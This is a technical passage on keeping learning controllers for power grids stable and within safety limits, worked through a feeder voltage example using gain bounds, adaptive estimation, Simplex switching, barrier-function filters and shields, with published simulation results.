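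Stewart and colleagues recommend increasing the controller's authority in stages. It first runs alongside the operators without acting, then recommends actions for them to approve, and finally acts alone once it has met clear criteria. Their example of a criterion is that 99% of its recommendations proved correct, which for the feeder would still allow about three wrong actions a day. A better criterion would limit the severity of the errors, for example by requiring that no wrong recommendation would have taken the voltage outside 0.96 to 1.04 at any X up to 0.8.

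They also want every system to have a manual override and to return control to people or to conservative rules when its outputs look abnormal. Conservative rules are the better choice for the feeder, because an operator who has not been following it would have five minutes to understand the situation and act, probably during a storm with other feeders in trouble.

An adaptive controller also has authority over its own parameters. The owner should limit which parameters it may change, within what range and how fast. Keeping the model's X between 0.4 and 0.8 would rule out the last case in the hazard table.

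### An operating domain that instruments can check

The operating domain is a promise about when the safety claims hold, so something has to detect when they stop holding. Phrases such as "normal weather" or "conditions similar to the training data" are useless for this unless someone turns them into measurements. For the feeder, a workable domain might be:

- net demand between −4 and 6 MW at the substation meter, the range that the tests covered;
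- a voltage reading less than one minute old, according to its time stamp;
- switch positions that match a configuration engineers have tested, according to signals from the switches;
- confirmation from the inverters that they carried out the last command.

When any condition fails, the fallback controller takes over and the parameters stop changing. The owner also has to decide when the learning controller resumes control. If it resumed as soon as demand fell below 6 MW, demand hovering around that figure would make the two controllers swap every few minutes. Requiring half an hour inside the domain first would prevent this.

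The hardest condition to check is the value of X. No meter measures it, and many switches on distribution feeders send no position signal. The controller could estimate X from the voltage's response to its own actions, but only if those actions are large enough. Other causes can move the voltage by up to 0.01 either way, so an action u changes it by 0.4u ± 0.01 on the normal route and 0.8u ± 0.01 on the longer one. These ranges overlap unless u exceeds 0.05, or 1 megavar. A controller that is working well makes smaller corrections, so it could run for days on the longer route without any single response revealing the change. The owner can pay for position signals, schedule occasional test actions, or require the controller to be safe across the whole range of X. Yeh and colleagues propose a controller that learns X as it runs. It starts with a range of values, which the owner can build from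 the possible switch positions, and narrows it as voltage readings rule values out. They prove that the voltage will break its limits only a bounded number of times, not that it never will.

### Keeping clear of protection

The controller should have no authority over relays, because they limit the damage when it is wrong. Software could adjust a relay's threshold to suit conditions and so avoid unnecessary trips, which cut off customers. But if the reward penalises outages, training will favour higher thresholds, which prevent trips every month and do harm only in the rare fault that the relay was installed for. Stewart and colleagues similarly base the limits on an action's consequences. They say software may send customers outage messages unaided, but a person should supervise AI that operates a transmission breaker.

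A controller that cannot change relay settings can still cause a relay to trip. Suppose an overvoltage relay on the feeder trips at 1.10. With X at 0.8, an uncapped controller that wrongly adds 2 megavars at a voltage of 1.03 raises it to 1.11, crossing both the safe limit and the relay threshold in one action. With a cap of 1 megavar, a wrong action at 1.05 raises the voltage to 1.09, but a disturbance of 0.01 in the same five minutes would bring it to the relay threshold. The engineer who sets the relay and the one who sets the cap therefore need to work from the same numbers, and a change to either setting should trigger a review of both.

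## Choosing a learning rule that keeps the system stable

A system is stable if the effect of a disturbance dies away. A controller can stay within every limit on its authority and still make the system unstable, so that each correction leaves a larger error than the one before. Engineers can check the stability of a fixed controller with routine calculations. If the parameters change, the proof has to cover every value they may take and the changes between them. Several methods provide such a proof, and they differ mainly in what the owner has to know about the grid beforehand.

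### Two warnings from adaptive control

Adaptive control, the design of controllers that adjust themselves while they run, goes back about seventy years. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) trace its history and main stability results. The field's best-known accident happened on 15 November 1967, when an X-15, an American rocket plane, broke up while descending from about 81 km, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. The flight controller adjusted its own gain, the strength of its response to an error, to cope with both thin and thick air. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly and lowered it when the oscillation grew.

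On that flight, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls, and the aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. Adams recovered from the spin, but the controller then entered a sustained oscillation and kept the gain high instead of reducing it as the air thickened. The aircraft pitched more and more violently until it broke apart. The controller was one of several causes, and the pilot's disorientation was probably another.

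By about 1980, theorists had proved several adaptive schemes stable. Rohrs and colleagues then showed (1982, 1985) that a small omission from the plant model could make such schemes unstable despite the proofs. In their example, the designer's model described a plant that simply settles after a disturbance, and such a plant is stable at any feedback gain. The actual plant also had a fast, well-damped part that the model left out, and it became unstable at a gain of about 17. A small, steady oscillation from outside kept the error from vanishing completely, so the adaptation rule kept slowly raising the gain until it passed that limit.

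The proofs were correct, but the plant did not meet their assumptions. *Lyapunov-Based Output-Feedback Adaptive Stabilization of Minimum Phase Second-Order Systems* (Sane, Bernstein and Sussmann) describes the same pattern of outside disturbances, diverging parameters and eventual instability. The usual remedies are to stop adapting when the error is small, to pull the parameters gently back towards a starting value, or to confine them to a fixed range. The first works poorly if the threshold is badly chosen, and the second usually loses some accuracy. The third is the easiest to check, provided someone can work out what the range should be.

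### A safe range for one gain

On the feeder, the range takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let e = v − 1 be the voltage error, and suppose that the controller corrects it in proportion, u = −ke, where k is the correction gain. The feeder equation becomes

e(t+1) = (1 − kX) e(t) + w(t).

With k = 3 and no disturbance, each step on the normal route (X = 0.4) multiplies the error by −0.2, so an error of 0.02 shrinks to 0.004 in size after one correction. On the longer route (X = 0.8) the factor is −1.4, so the same error becomes −0.028, then 0.039, then −0.055, and the voltage leaves the safe set (±0.05) on the third step. The cap of 1 megavar per action from the previous section would stop the growth at about 0.02, but the inverters would keep swinging back and forth every five minutes.

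The standard tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. For the feeder, e² can serve as this function. Without disturbances, each step multiplies e² by (1 − kX)², which is below 1 when kX is between 0 and 2. The gain k must therefore stay below 5 on the normal route and below 2.5 on the longer one.

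Stability alone does not keep the voltage in the safe set, because new disturbances keep arriving. Without the cap, disturbances of at most 0.01 each can build the error up to 0.01 / (1 − |1 − kX|):

| Gain k | Largest error, normal route | Largest error, longer route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 2.4 | 0.010 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.013 | grows without limit |

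A gain of 2.4 is stable on both routes, but on the longer one, disturbances that alternate in sign can push the voltage out of the safe set within seven steps. A gain of 0.4 is too low to keep up with a steady change in demand on the normal route. The limit of 0.05 restricts the gain to between 0.5 and 2.25.

k may change at every step, for any reason, as long as it stays within that range. Every value in the range shrinks the error by at least a fifth before the next disturbance arrives. An error of 0.05 therefore falls to at most 0.04, and a disturbance of 0.01 can bring it back to at most 0.05. The proof requires only that the range is enforced and the inverters have spare capacity, so it holds however the controller learns.

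The stability proof depends on fresh readings. If each correction uses a reading that is one step old, the stability condition tightens from kX < 2 to kX < 1, and the gain has to stay below 1.25 on the longer route. A gain of 2, which is comfortably stable in the table, would then produce a growing oscillation. The operating domain's rule that readings must be less than a minute old is therefore one of the proof's assumptions, and a reviewer should check that the operating domain and the proof agree.

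### Building stability into the policy

A neural network has thousands of parameters instead of one gain, but its designer can restrict them in a similar way. In *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2021) consider a network of buses where each inverter measures only its own voltage. They prove that the voltages settle if each controller's output is zero at zero error, increases with the error, and has a slope below a limit kᵢ for its bus. The designer must choose these limits for the whole grid together, so that the matrix 2X⁻¹ − diag(k₁, …, k_N) is positive definite. For a single bus, this condition reduces to k < 2/X, as on the feeder.

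In this design, the neural network's response curve is made of straight pieces, and the slope of each piece is a sum of the network's weights. Clipping those sums keeps every slope below its limit, so the policy stays in the stable class after every training step.

Choosing the limits well enlarges the region in which the controller can learn. Cui and colleagues give an example with two controlled buses, where a single shared limit would be about 2.0. Choosing separate limits to maximize the permitted region, with both buses weighted equally, gives about 7.3 for one bus and 1.5 for the other. Later work, such as *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025), relaxes the condition further for controllers that can exchange data.

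The proof assumes that X is known and that the voltages are already near their target. Cui and colleagues argue that a utility can estimate X offline from smart-meter data. Estimating X on the feeder's normal route would give a slope limit of 5, twice the limit for the longer route. An owner who expects switching should compute the limits for the worst layout and accept slower voltage correction on the usual one.

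A similar argument works for frequency control, with stored energy as the Lyapunov function. For one generator with inertia M and speed deviation ω, this function is ½Mω². If the controller's power always opposes the deviation, it drains this energy whatever the value of M. The established part of the frequency controller described in the first section then returns the frequency exactly to nominal. This simple model sets no limit on how strongly the controller can respond, but it omits the delays in the converters that deliver the power. Rohrs and colleagues exploited that kind of omission, so the slope of a frequency controller also needs an upper limit, which must come from a model or test that includes the delay.

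The policies above learn offline, but *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (Dong and Cui, 2026) lets every bus keep adjusting its gain in service. A bus holds its gain fixed while it records 2T voltage readings, then uses them to update the gain within a permitted interval. Surprisingly, the record from one bus is enough to work out how its gain affects a cost for the whole network. In the shortest case, T = 1, the slope of the cost with respect to the gain is −2e(0)e(1), where e is the voltage error, plus a small term that discourages large gains. The gain rises if the error keeps its sign after a correction, because the correction was too weak, and falls if the sign flips, because the correction overshot.

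This calculation is exact only while demand and solar output are constant. During a long sunny morning, the voltage may stay high because generation keeps rising, and the rule will raise the gain even though the correction was the right size. This is the same slow drift seen in the 1980s, except that here the gain cannot rise past the upper end of the interval, which is 2.25 on the feeder. The voltage therefore stays inside the safe set even if the rule has been raising the gain by mistake for hours.

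### Learning the grid as a set of possibilities

A range that is safe for every layout makes the controller slower than necessary on most days. Yeh and colleagues avoid some of this slowdown by tracking which values of X are still possible.

Suppose that disturbances on a calm night are at most 0.005. The controller reduces reactive power by 0.05, or 1 megavar, and the voltage falls by 0.035. Disturbances may have raised or lowered the voltage by up to 0.005, so the inverters lowered it by 0.030 to 0.040. Dividing by 0.05 puts X between 0.6 and 0.8. This step alone rules out the normal route, where X is 0.4. Each later step gives another interval, and the controller keeps only the values of X that lie in all of them.

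The controller picks one value from the remaining set and chooses an action that would keep the voltage within limits even if that value were slightly wrong. If the voltage breaks a limit anyway, the chosen value must have been more than slightly wrong, and the new measurement excludes it. The estimate then has to move, and it can only move so far within a set that keeps shrinking. This is why the number of violations is finite. When the size of the disturbances is known, it is at most

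2γD/ρ + 1,

where D is the width of the starting range, ρ is the model error that the controller can tolerate, and γ measures how far the estimate may wander on its way to the final set.

For the feeder, D is 0.4 and γ is 1. With a voltage margin of 0.01 for model error and a reactive-power range of 0.6, ρ is about 0.017 and the bound is 49 violations. This is reassuring if the layout never changes again, but if operators switch the line every hour, the controller takes only 12 actions between changes, and all 12 could lead to violations without exceeding the bound.

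For a large network the formula says almost nothing. X for 55 buses has 1,540 separate entries, and γ for the method that Yeh and colleagues ran works out at a number with more than 2,400 digits. A better method would bring it down to about 770 but takes too long to compute. The practical case therefore rests on their simulations of one day on a 56-bus network from the utility Southern California Edison, with measurements every six seconds:

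| Starting knowledge of the grid | Steps with a violation, linear model | Steps with a violation, nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 662 | 16 |
| Layout of the first 14 buses | 917 | 0.5 |
| Layout and line values of the first 14 buses | 1,086 | 0.5 |
| Everything | 88 | 0 |

Except for the last row, these figures are averages over four starting guesses, out of 14,400 steps. The typical violation was small, a fraction of 1% of the nominal voltage in the linear runs that started with no knowledge. Surprisingly, partial knowledge made the linear results worse, though they varied widely between starting guesses. The inverters in these runs had less than half the capacity that the theorem requires, so even the controller with full knowledge could break limits. The nonlinear model is more realistic and its results are much better, but they come from a simulation of a single day.

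The set of possible X values can also show that the feeder's layout has changed. If operators return the feeder to the normal route, the next 1-megavar action moves the voltage by about 0.02, which implies an X between 0.3 and 0.5. No X fits both this range and the earlier range of 0.6 to 0.8, so the set is empty. Yeh and colleagues treat an empty set as proof that the layout has changed, and their controller discards its data and starts again.

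This alarm can miss a change in the dangerous direction for a while, because the controller learns little about X from small corrections, as the previous section showed. If operators switch to the longer route and the controller still assumes an X of 0.4, a full correction would overshoot, raising the voltage from 0.94 to 1.06. The cap of 1 megavar per action prevents this by limiting the first step to 0.98, which is still a large enough rise for the controller to detect the change. A message from the switch would alert the controller sooner and should empty the set immediately.

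### Exploring from settings known to be safe

Both approaches so far start from an equation for the grid. Without a good equation, the controller can learn by cautious trial. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the result of each untried setting, with a margin of error that widens with distance from the settings already tried. In 2015 Sui and colleagues used this model in an algorithm called SafeOpt. It begins with settings that engineers know to be safe, tries a new one only if even the worst result within the margin of error meets the limit, and uses each result to extend the safe region. In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues combined the idea with a Lyapunov function, so that a learning controller explores only states from which it can return, and tested the method on a simulated pendulum.

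Such deliberate trials would have helped in the Indiana house, where the controller never varied the heating just to gather data. However, the guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability, and only if the engineer has correctly stated how abruptly the result can change between neighbouring settings.

This second condition is easy to get wrong on the feeder because the error is nearly flat over most of the safe range of gains and rises steeply at its edge, as is common near a stability limit. Measurements from the middle of the range therefore don't show how quickly the error grows at the edge. Suppose an engineer has tried gains of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the normal route and recorded largest errors of 0.025, 0.0125, 0.0125 and 0.025. Neighbouring results differ by at most 0.0125, so the engineer allows some margin and assumes that the error never changes by more than 0.02 per unit of gain.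 Under that assumption, the error could rise from 0.025 at a gain of 4 to 0.05 no sooner than a gain of 5.25. The algorithm would accept any gain up to 5.25, although the feeder becomes unstable at 5. The engineer still needs some knowledge of the physics, at least to set a hard upper limit on the gain.

Basic SafeOpt assumes that a setting that was safe yesterday is safe today, but drift can make that false. All four results came from the normal route, and gains of 3 and 4 are unstable after switching. An owner can treat the switch position as an additional input and explore each layout separately, but this requires more trials. That may be acceptable for heating a building. For a rare layout during a storm, there will be no time for trials, so a range worked out in advance is the better protection.

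### Rejecting an update before it takes effect

An owner may also want to keep a learning algorithm that nobody can analyse. *Stable adaptive control with online learning* (Ng and Kim, 2004) proposes leaving the algorithm alone and testing each set of gains it produces. Ng and Kim had aircraft in mind, and noted that showing convincingly that 100 aircraft could each fly safely for 10,000 hours would take a million hours of test flights.

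Switching between controllers can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own, so testing each new one separately is not enough. Ng and Kim give an example with two controllers. Under either one alone, any disturbance eventually shrinks by a tenth at every step. Before it shrinks, however, one controller turns an error in the first quantity into an error ten times as large in the second, and the other does the same from the second to the first. A system that alternates between them at every step multiplies a disturbance by about 100 every two steps. This can happen with a controller for several buses, but not with the single feeder gain.

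Ng and Kim's test therefore includes the recent past. It represents each step by a matrix that describes how errors carry over to the next step, and multiplies the matrices over a window of N steps, with the proposed controller in use for only the last step. The product must shrink every possible error by at least a fraction ε. The test repeats this with the proposed controller in use for the last two steps, then three, up to all N. If any product fails, the system keeps its old gains. Ng and Kim prove that the system remains stable whatever the learning algorithm proposes. In the alternating example, with a window of 150 steps, the test allowed a switch only about once every 140 steps, and the system stayed stable.

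Ng and Kim also simulated a Boeing 747 whose controller continually estimated how noisy its sensors were. On rare occasions an update overshot and made the estimated noise negative, which is impossible, and from then on the software stopped using the sensor readings. This sent the aircraft into growing oscillations, but when the test was added, the system rejected the faulty gains and carried on. Ng and Kim had not designed the test with this bug in mind. The main attraction of checking a learning algorithm's output instead of its code is that the check can catch faults its designers did not anticipate.

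With a window of one step and ε = 0.2, a gain k passes the test on the feeder if |1 − kX| is at most 0.8. When both values of X are checked, gains from 0.5 to 2.25 pass, the same range found earlier, and k = 3 fails. If only X = 0.4 is checked, k = 3 passes, so the result depends heavily on the model used in the test. The theorem assumes linear behaviour and a known model. Ng and Kim suggest checking every model in a set of possible models, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the window.

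Two further weaknesses matter for a grid. The theorem says that errors stay bounded, not that they stay small, and for the alternating example the bound exceeds 10¹⁵⁰ times the disturbance. The actual errors stayed small, but someone who needs the voltage within 5% has to calculate that separately. Rejecting an update also leaves the old gains in service, and after a change in the grid those may be the dangerous ones. The test should therefore run on the current controller as well whenever the model changes, with the fallback controller ready if both fail. (The section on releasing updates covers who approves and restores versions.)

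The "safe adaptive control" of Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov does not need a known model of the plant. It assumes only that at least one of the candidate controllers can stabilise the plant. Without a model, however, the system can detect a bad candidate only from the plant's behaviour. On a feeder, the voltage may breach its limits before this happens, so the method gives less protection during learning than one that uses a known model.

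### Limits that hold only on average

Much of the work published as safe reinforcement learning offers none of these proofs and usually relies on the soft limits described in the first section, where training aims only to keep the expected total cost of violations below a budget. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that the training signal fades as violations become rare. Training on an average therefore gives little weight to the rare events that matter most.

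Discounting makes this worse because later costs, like later rewards, count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an action every five minutes, a violation 24 hours from now counts for about 6% of one that happens now. A policy can therefore stay within its budget by postponing violations.

Hao and colleagues also distinguish a state that is safe now from one that can stay safe. On the feeder, a voltage of 0.955 is within the limits, but if the inverters are already at full output and demand is still rising, the controller can't prevent a breach at the next step. The researchers train a risk score between 0 and 1 that is zero only if the policy will stay within the limits from that state onwards. They prove that their updates can both raise the reward and lower the expected risk, but the proof requires exact gradients and a sufficiently small step size, whereas real training estimates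 gradients from samples. Even when an update does lower the expected risk, it doesn't guarantee that any particular action is safe. Where a limit has to hold at every step, designers usually check each action separately, for example with the barrier functions in the frequency controller AdapSafe, which the next section explains.

Learned safety scores can also make matters worse. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, trained controllers to relieve overloaded lines by switching connections on two simulated grids. One comparison took an existing learning method, ACE, and added a safety critic, a second network that predicts future violations:

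| Share of time steps with a violation | ACE | ACE with safety critic |
|---|---|---|
| 36-bus grid, line overload | 1.38% | 1.50% |
| 36-bus grid, voltage | 2.46% | 3.67% |
| 118-bus grid, line overload | 0.85% | 0.49% |
| 118-bus grid, voltage | 6.79% | 3.11% |

Violations rose on the smaller grid and fell by roughly half on the larger one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critic penalised some harmless actions on the smaller grid and was more useful on the larger one, where there are more bad actions to avoid. Chance may also have contributed, since the smaller grid had only ten test episodes. The controller with the critic kept both grids running longer before they collapsed, so it may have faced more difficult hours.

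Another possible explanation is that the penalty never applied. It applies only when the critic's output exceeds a tolerated level, which Zhang and colleagues set at 1, and the output is always below 1. If the software matches the published settings, the critic could influence the policy only through the layers it shares with the network that predicts reward. A reviewer can catch this kind of fault by asking how often the safety term was active during training.

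## Limiting the controller's actions at run time

A safety filter sits between the learning controller and the equipment. It checks each proposed action and changes or blocks any that could take the plant out of the safe set. The check does not depend on how the controller chose the action. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can therefore verify the filter once, without repeating the work whenever the controller changes.

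This is a large advantage for an adaptive controller, which may change every few minutes. But safety then depends on the filter's model of the grid, its measurements and whatever it does in place of a rejected action. Hobbs and colleagues add that owners still need some confidence in the main controller.

One such filter has been flying on F-16 fighters since 2014. It predicts the path the aircraft would take in a standard recovery, a roll to wings level and then a pull-up, and performs the recovery if that path is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn. Such filters have no comparable record in energy systems, and the experiments below all took place in simulation.

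### One action on the feeder

Suppose that the feeder voltage is 1.02 and the policy proposes to add 2 megavars, so u = 0.10. The filter knows only that X lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Leaving out other disturbances for the moment, the next voltage is 1.02 + Xu, which must not exceed 1.05 for any X in that range. Adding reactive power raises the voltage most when X is largest, so the condition is

1.02 + 0.8u ≤ 1.05, or u ≤ 0.0375.

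The filter cuts the action to 0.0375, which is 0.75 megavars. The voltage rises to 1.035 on the normal route and to exactly 1.05 on the longer one.

Now suppose operators supply the feeder by a third route that the engineers weren't told about, and X is really 1.0. The same action takes the voltage to 1.0575. The arithmetic was correct, but the guarantee fails because X was outside the assumed range.

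Disturbances can raise the voltage by up to 0.01 before the next action. Allowing for them lowers the limit on u to 0.025, or half a megavar. That margin would be too small on the third route, where the voltage could still reach 1.055.

### States from which the plant can stay safe

Checking only the next state is not enough, because a voltage can be within its limits when a breach is already unavoidable (see the previous section). A set of states is invariant if a controller can keep the plant inside the set indefinitely once it starts there. The set is robustly invariant if the controller can do this for every disturbance and every model in a stated range.

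The hardest case on the feeder is a voltage at the edge of the allowed range. At 1.05, a disturbance could add another 0.01, so the controller has to lower the voltage by at least 0.01. The smallest X is now the worst case because it makes the correction weakest, and u must be −0.025 or lower. To keep the voltage from falling below 0.95 on the longer route, u must also be at least −0.1125. Any u from −0.1125 to −0.025 works on both routes, and the same reasoning applies at 0.95.

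The range from 0.95 to 1.05 is therefore robustly invariant as long as the inverters can still adjust their output. A long run of disturbances in one direction would eventually use up their capacity, so the proof also depends on the operating domain's demand limits of −4 to 6 MW, which always leave the inverters enough spare capacity.

For a larger system, engineers can use the contour lines of a Lyapunov function. The state cannot cross a contour line outwards, so each one encloses an invariant set. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the methods for finding such sets scale poorly to complex systems and often produce a set much smaller than the largest possible. A small set is safe but makes the filter intervene unnecessarily.

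Invariance is also a weaker property than stability. On the longer route, with no disturbances, a policy could swing the voltage from 1.05 to 0.95 and back by moving 2.5 megavars each way every five minutes, and every action would pass the filter. An owner who adds a filter therefore still needs the gain limits from the previous section.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex design combines a learning controller, a verified fallback controller and a rule for switching between them. At each step:

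1. The learning controller proposes an action.
2. The switching rule predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If the fallback could keep the plant safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes over at once, while it can still recover.
5. Control returns to the learning controller when a separate return condition holds.

On the feeder, the fallback might be the proportional rule from the previous section with a gain of 1. The proposal to add 2 megavars when the voltage is 1.02 could raise it to 1.10 on the longer route. The run-time rule rejects the proposal, and the fallback removes 0.4 megavars instead.

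Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, used this design to protect a neural network that controls the voltage of a solar inverter. Their fallback was a droop controller, a standard proportional rule, for which they computed a barrier certificate. The certificate is a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and cannot fall below zero while the fallback is in control. The switching rule estimates h one step ahead under the network's proposed action and subtracts the largest possible error in that estimate. It switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less, or if the state is too close to the edge of the region where the error bound holds.

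The tests ran on a real-time grid simulator, with the controller acting every 3.2 milliseconds and voltage limits 3% above and below nominal. To find out how early the rule intervenes, Damare and colleagues replaced the learning controller with one that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the rule switched controllers after 127.4 steps on average. Without the switch, the voltage would have crossed the limit after an average of 130.2 steps, about 9 milliseconds later.

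The neural network was also worth using because it settled the voltage faster than the droop controller. With the solar inverter connected to the main grid, it took 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller, and it never triggered the switch in those runs. The researchers then searched for slightly altered inputs that would mislead the network. In three microgrid layouts, 100,000 starting states yielded eight, six and five such inputs. All 19 led to a voltage breach when the network ran alone, but none did with the switch in place.

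The network in this experiment was adaptive because it retrained while the fallback was in control. Under the return rule, the fallback stays in control until h is large enough to remain positive for *m* more steps at its current rate of change. With *m* = 2, the retrained network still failed from some of the 19 states. With *m* = 3 or 4, the network had more time to retrain and handled all 19. But these were the same states that had triggered the retraining, so the result is only weak evidence of how the network would handle new ones.

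On average, retraining finished 0.3 milliseconds after the return condition was met. A new version of the controller could therefore take control within a tenth of a second after the old one failed, too soon for anyone to test it, so the switch was the only protection.

The proof assumes an accurate model. In the layout connected to the main grid, the model and the simulator differed by less than 0.1% in voltage, while the rule switched about 0.5% below the limit. Real microgrids have noise and model uncertainty, which Damare and colleagues leave to future work. The certificate also grew from 41 terms with one power source to 92 with three, so the method may be hard to extend to a large grid.

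### Correcting the action instead of replacing it

Simplex discards a rejected action completely. A filter based on a control barrier function instead looks for the nearest acceptable one. The function h(x) is zero at the edge of an invariant set and positive inside it. If the plant follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter requires

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first term is the rate at which h changes. Well inside the set, α(h) is large and h may fall quickly, but at the edge α(h) is zero and h must not fall at all. The inequality is linear in u, so a computer can quickly find the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

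The feeder acts in steps, so the matching condition is h(t+1) ≥ (1 − λ)h(t), with λ above 0 and at most 1. For the upper voltage limit, h is 1.05 − v. At a voltage of 1.02, h is 0.03 and the condition becomes 0.8u ≤ 0.03λ. With λ = 1, the limit on u is 0.0375, as before. Lowering λ to 0.5 halves this limit to 0.01875, so the voltage approaches its own limit more gradually.

The table compares the two designs when the policy proposes to add 2 megavars at 1.02, again without disturbances:

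| Design | Action taken (megavars) | Voltage, X = 0.4 | Voltage, X = 0.8 | Voltage, X = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +2 | 1.060 | 1.100 | 1.120 |
| Simplex, fallback gain 1 | −0.4 | 1.012 | 1.004 | 1.000 |
| Barrier function, λ = 1 | +0.75 | 1.035 | 1.050 | 1.0575 |
| Barrier function, λ = 0.5 | +0.375 | 1.028 | 1.035 | 1.039 |

Simplex looks safest on the unknown route only because the proposal was so extreme. If the policy had proposed 0.75 megavars, the switching rule would have accepted it and the voltage would have reached 1.0575. A smaller λ does protect against a wrong model, but it makes the filter intervene more often. Without disturbances, the voltage cannot cross its limit as long as λX is at most 0.8, so λ = 0.5 is safe for X up to 1.6.

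*AdapSafe*, by Wan, Sun and colleagues, applies a barrier filter to frequency control on a simulation of Great Britain's grid in 2030. After a loss of generation, a learned policy adjusts the output of renewable plants, and the frequency must not fall by more than 0.8 Hz. The filter adds the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. It tightens α as the frequency approaches the limit, and a statistical model estimates the errors in the filter's grid model. The policy uses meta-learning, training on many variants of the grid so that it can adjust quickly to a new one.

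The researchers compared five controllers on 50 randomly chosen test cases:

| Controller | Largest fall in frequency (Hz) | Times beyond the 0.8 Hz limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional adaptive controller | 0.947 | 54 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.833 | 57 |
| With meta-learning, no filter | 0.844 | 22 |
| With filter, no meta-learning | 0.825 | 12 |
| AdapSafe (filter and meta-learning) | 0.797 | 0 |

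AdapSafe was the only controller that never broke the limit, and it used less than half the control effort of the controller with a filter but no meta-learning. The latter never broke the limit in training but did so 12 times in testing, so the filter alone did not enforce the limit.

There are two likely reasons. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter's model may not match the real grid. They also include a slack variable, which relaxes the barrier condition when no available action can satisfy it. Both weaknesses remain in AdapSafe, whose worst case came within 0.003 Hz of the limit. With no breaches in fifty cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Those cases also came from the same ranges of inertia and lost generation used in training.

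A filter can also distort what an adaptive controller learns. If the training data record only the corrected actions, every action the policy tries appears safe, and the policy comes to depend on the filter's corrections. Wan and colleagues avoid this by recording the policy's original action and reducing its reward in proportion to the correction. Anyone reviewing a controller that learns with a filter in place should check which action the training data record.

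### Simulating each action first

Engineers often cannot write down a large invariant set for a complicated plant. A predictive safety filter instead simulates the proposed action for one step and then the fallback for several more. It accepts the action if the whole simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a small set known to be invariant, such as the plant at rest.

Each accepted action thus comes with a safe backup path. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the fallback then does not have to find a new safe path every time. If it fails, the system rejects the proposed action and follows the last safe path it found. They also warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model error.

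The filter can accept an unsafe action if it doesn't predict far enough ahead. Suppose a transformer is at 95 °C with a limit of 100 °C, and an action would heat it by 2 °C every five minutes. The fallback needs ten minutes to move the load elsewhere, during which the heating continues. A filter that predicts only the next five minutes expects 97 °C and accepts the action, while one that also simulates the fallback predicts 101 °C and rejects it.

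Filters that check discrete actions, such as opening a line, are often called shields. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tests one in Grid2Op, a simulator for grid-control research. The policy may disconnect one line or do nothing. The shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead. If the action would load any line above 98% of its rating, the shield rejects it and the controller does nothing.

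Under normal conditions, over 30 episodes of up to 200 steps, the shield raised average survival from 164.3 to 187.6 steps. Random actions behind the same shield lasted only 102.1 steps, so the shield could not make up for a bad policy. Malik then ran 20 episodes in which a line failed. These also included a two-level controller, whose policy chooses a broad strategy and leaves the execution to a lower layer:

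| Controller after a line outage | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Rejected actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50.35 | 121% | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |

In the middle row, the average peak was 114%, even though the shield was supposed to reject anything above 98%. This is probably because doing nothing is unsafe after an outage, since the remaining lines stay overloaded until someone relieves them. A shield needs to check its replacement action as well as the one it rejects.

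In another 20 episodes, the controller ran on a grid it had not been trained on and survived 190.2 steps on average. On a much larger grid, every version reached the 200-step limit, including the policy without a shield, so that test gives no evidence that the shield prevented a collapse.

The shield also makes its predictions with the same simulator used to test it, so they are far more accurate than they would be on a real grid. A utility's model has wrong line values and missing equipment, and the experiments do not measure how much protection would remain with such errors. Malik acknowledges that a real system would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator. The paper still contains drafting notes and gives two different accounts of what replaces a rejected action, so its numbers need independent confirmation.

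### Evidence from simulated patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026), a study of diabetes treatment, tests more thoroughly whether safety learned in training holds when the plant changes. The researchers trained policies with eight methods that try to respect safety limits during learning. Each policy recommended insulin and meals for one simulated patient, and the researchers then tested it on nine others with the same type of diabetes, measuring the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

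Seven of the methods kept the training patient in this range 83 to 89% of the time, but this fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on the new patients. The eighth method kept patients in range less than 40% of the time in both cases. Training on a single patient makes a large drop likely, and a utility would normally train on more varied conditions. Even so, the result suggests that limits learned on one feeder may not hold on the next.

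Kwon and colleagues then added a predictive shield. It uses a model that adjusts to each patient's recent data to forecast glucose over the next two hours for the most likely actions, and it penalizes actions predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dL. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, this raised the time in range by about 14 points for the two methods that gained most. The gains were smaller in the other groups, and two methods did slightly worse with type 1 patients.

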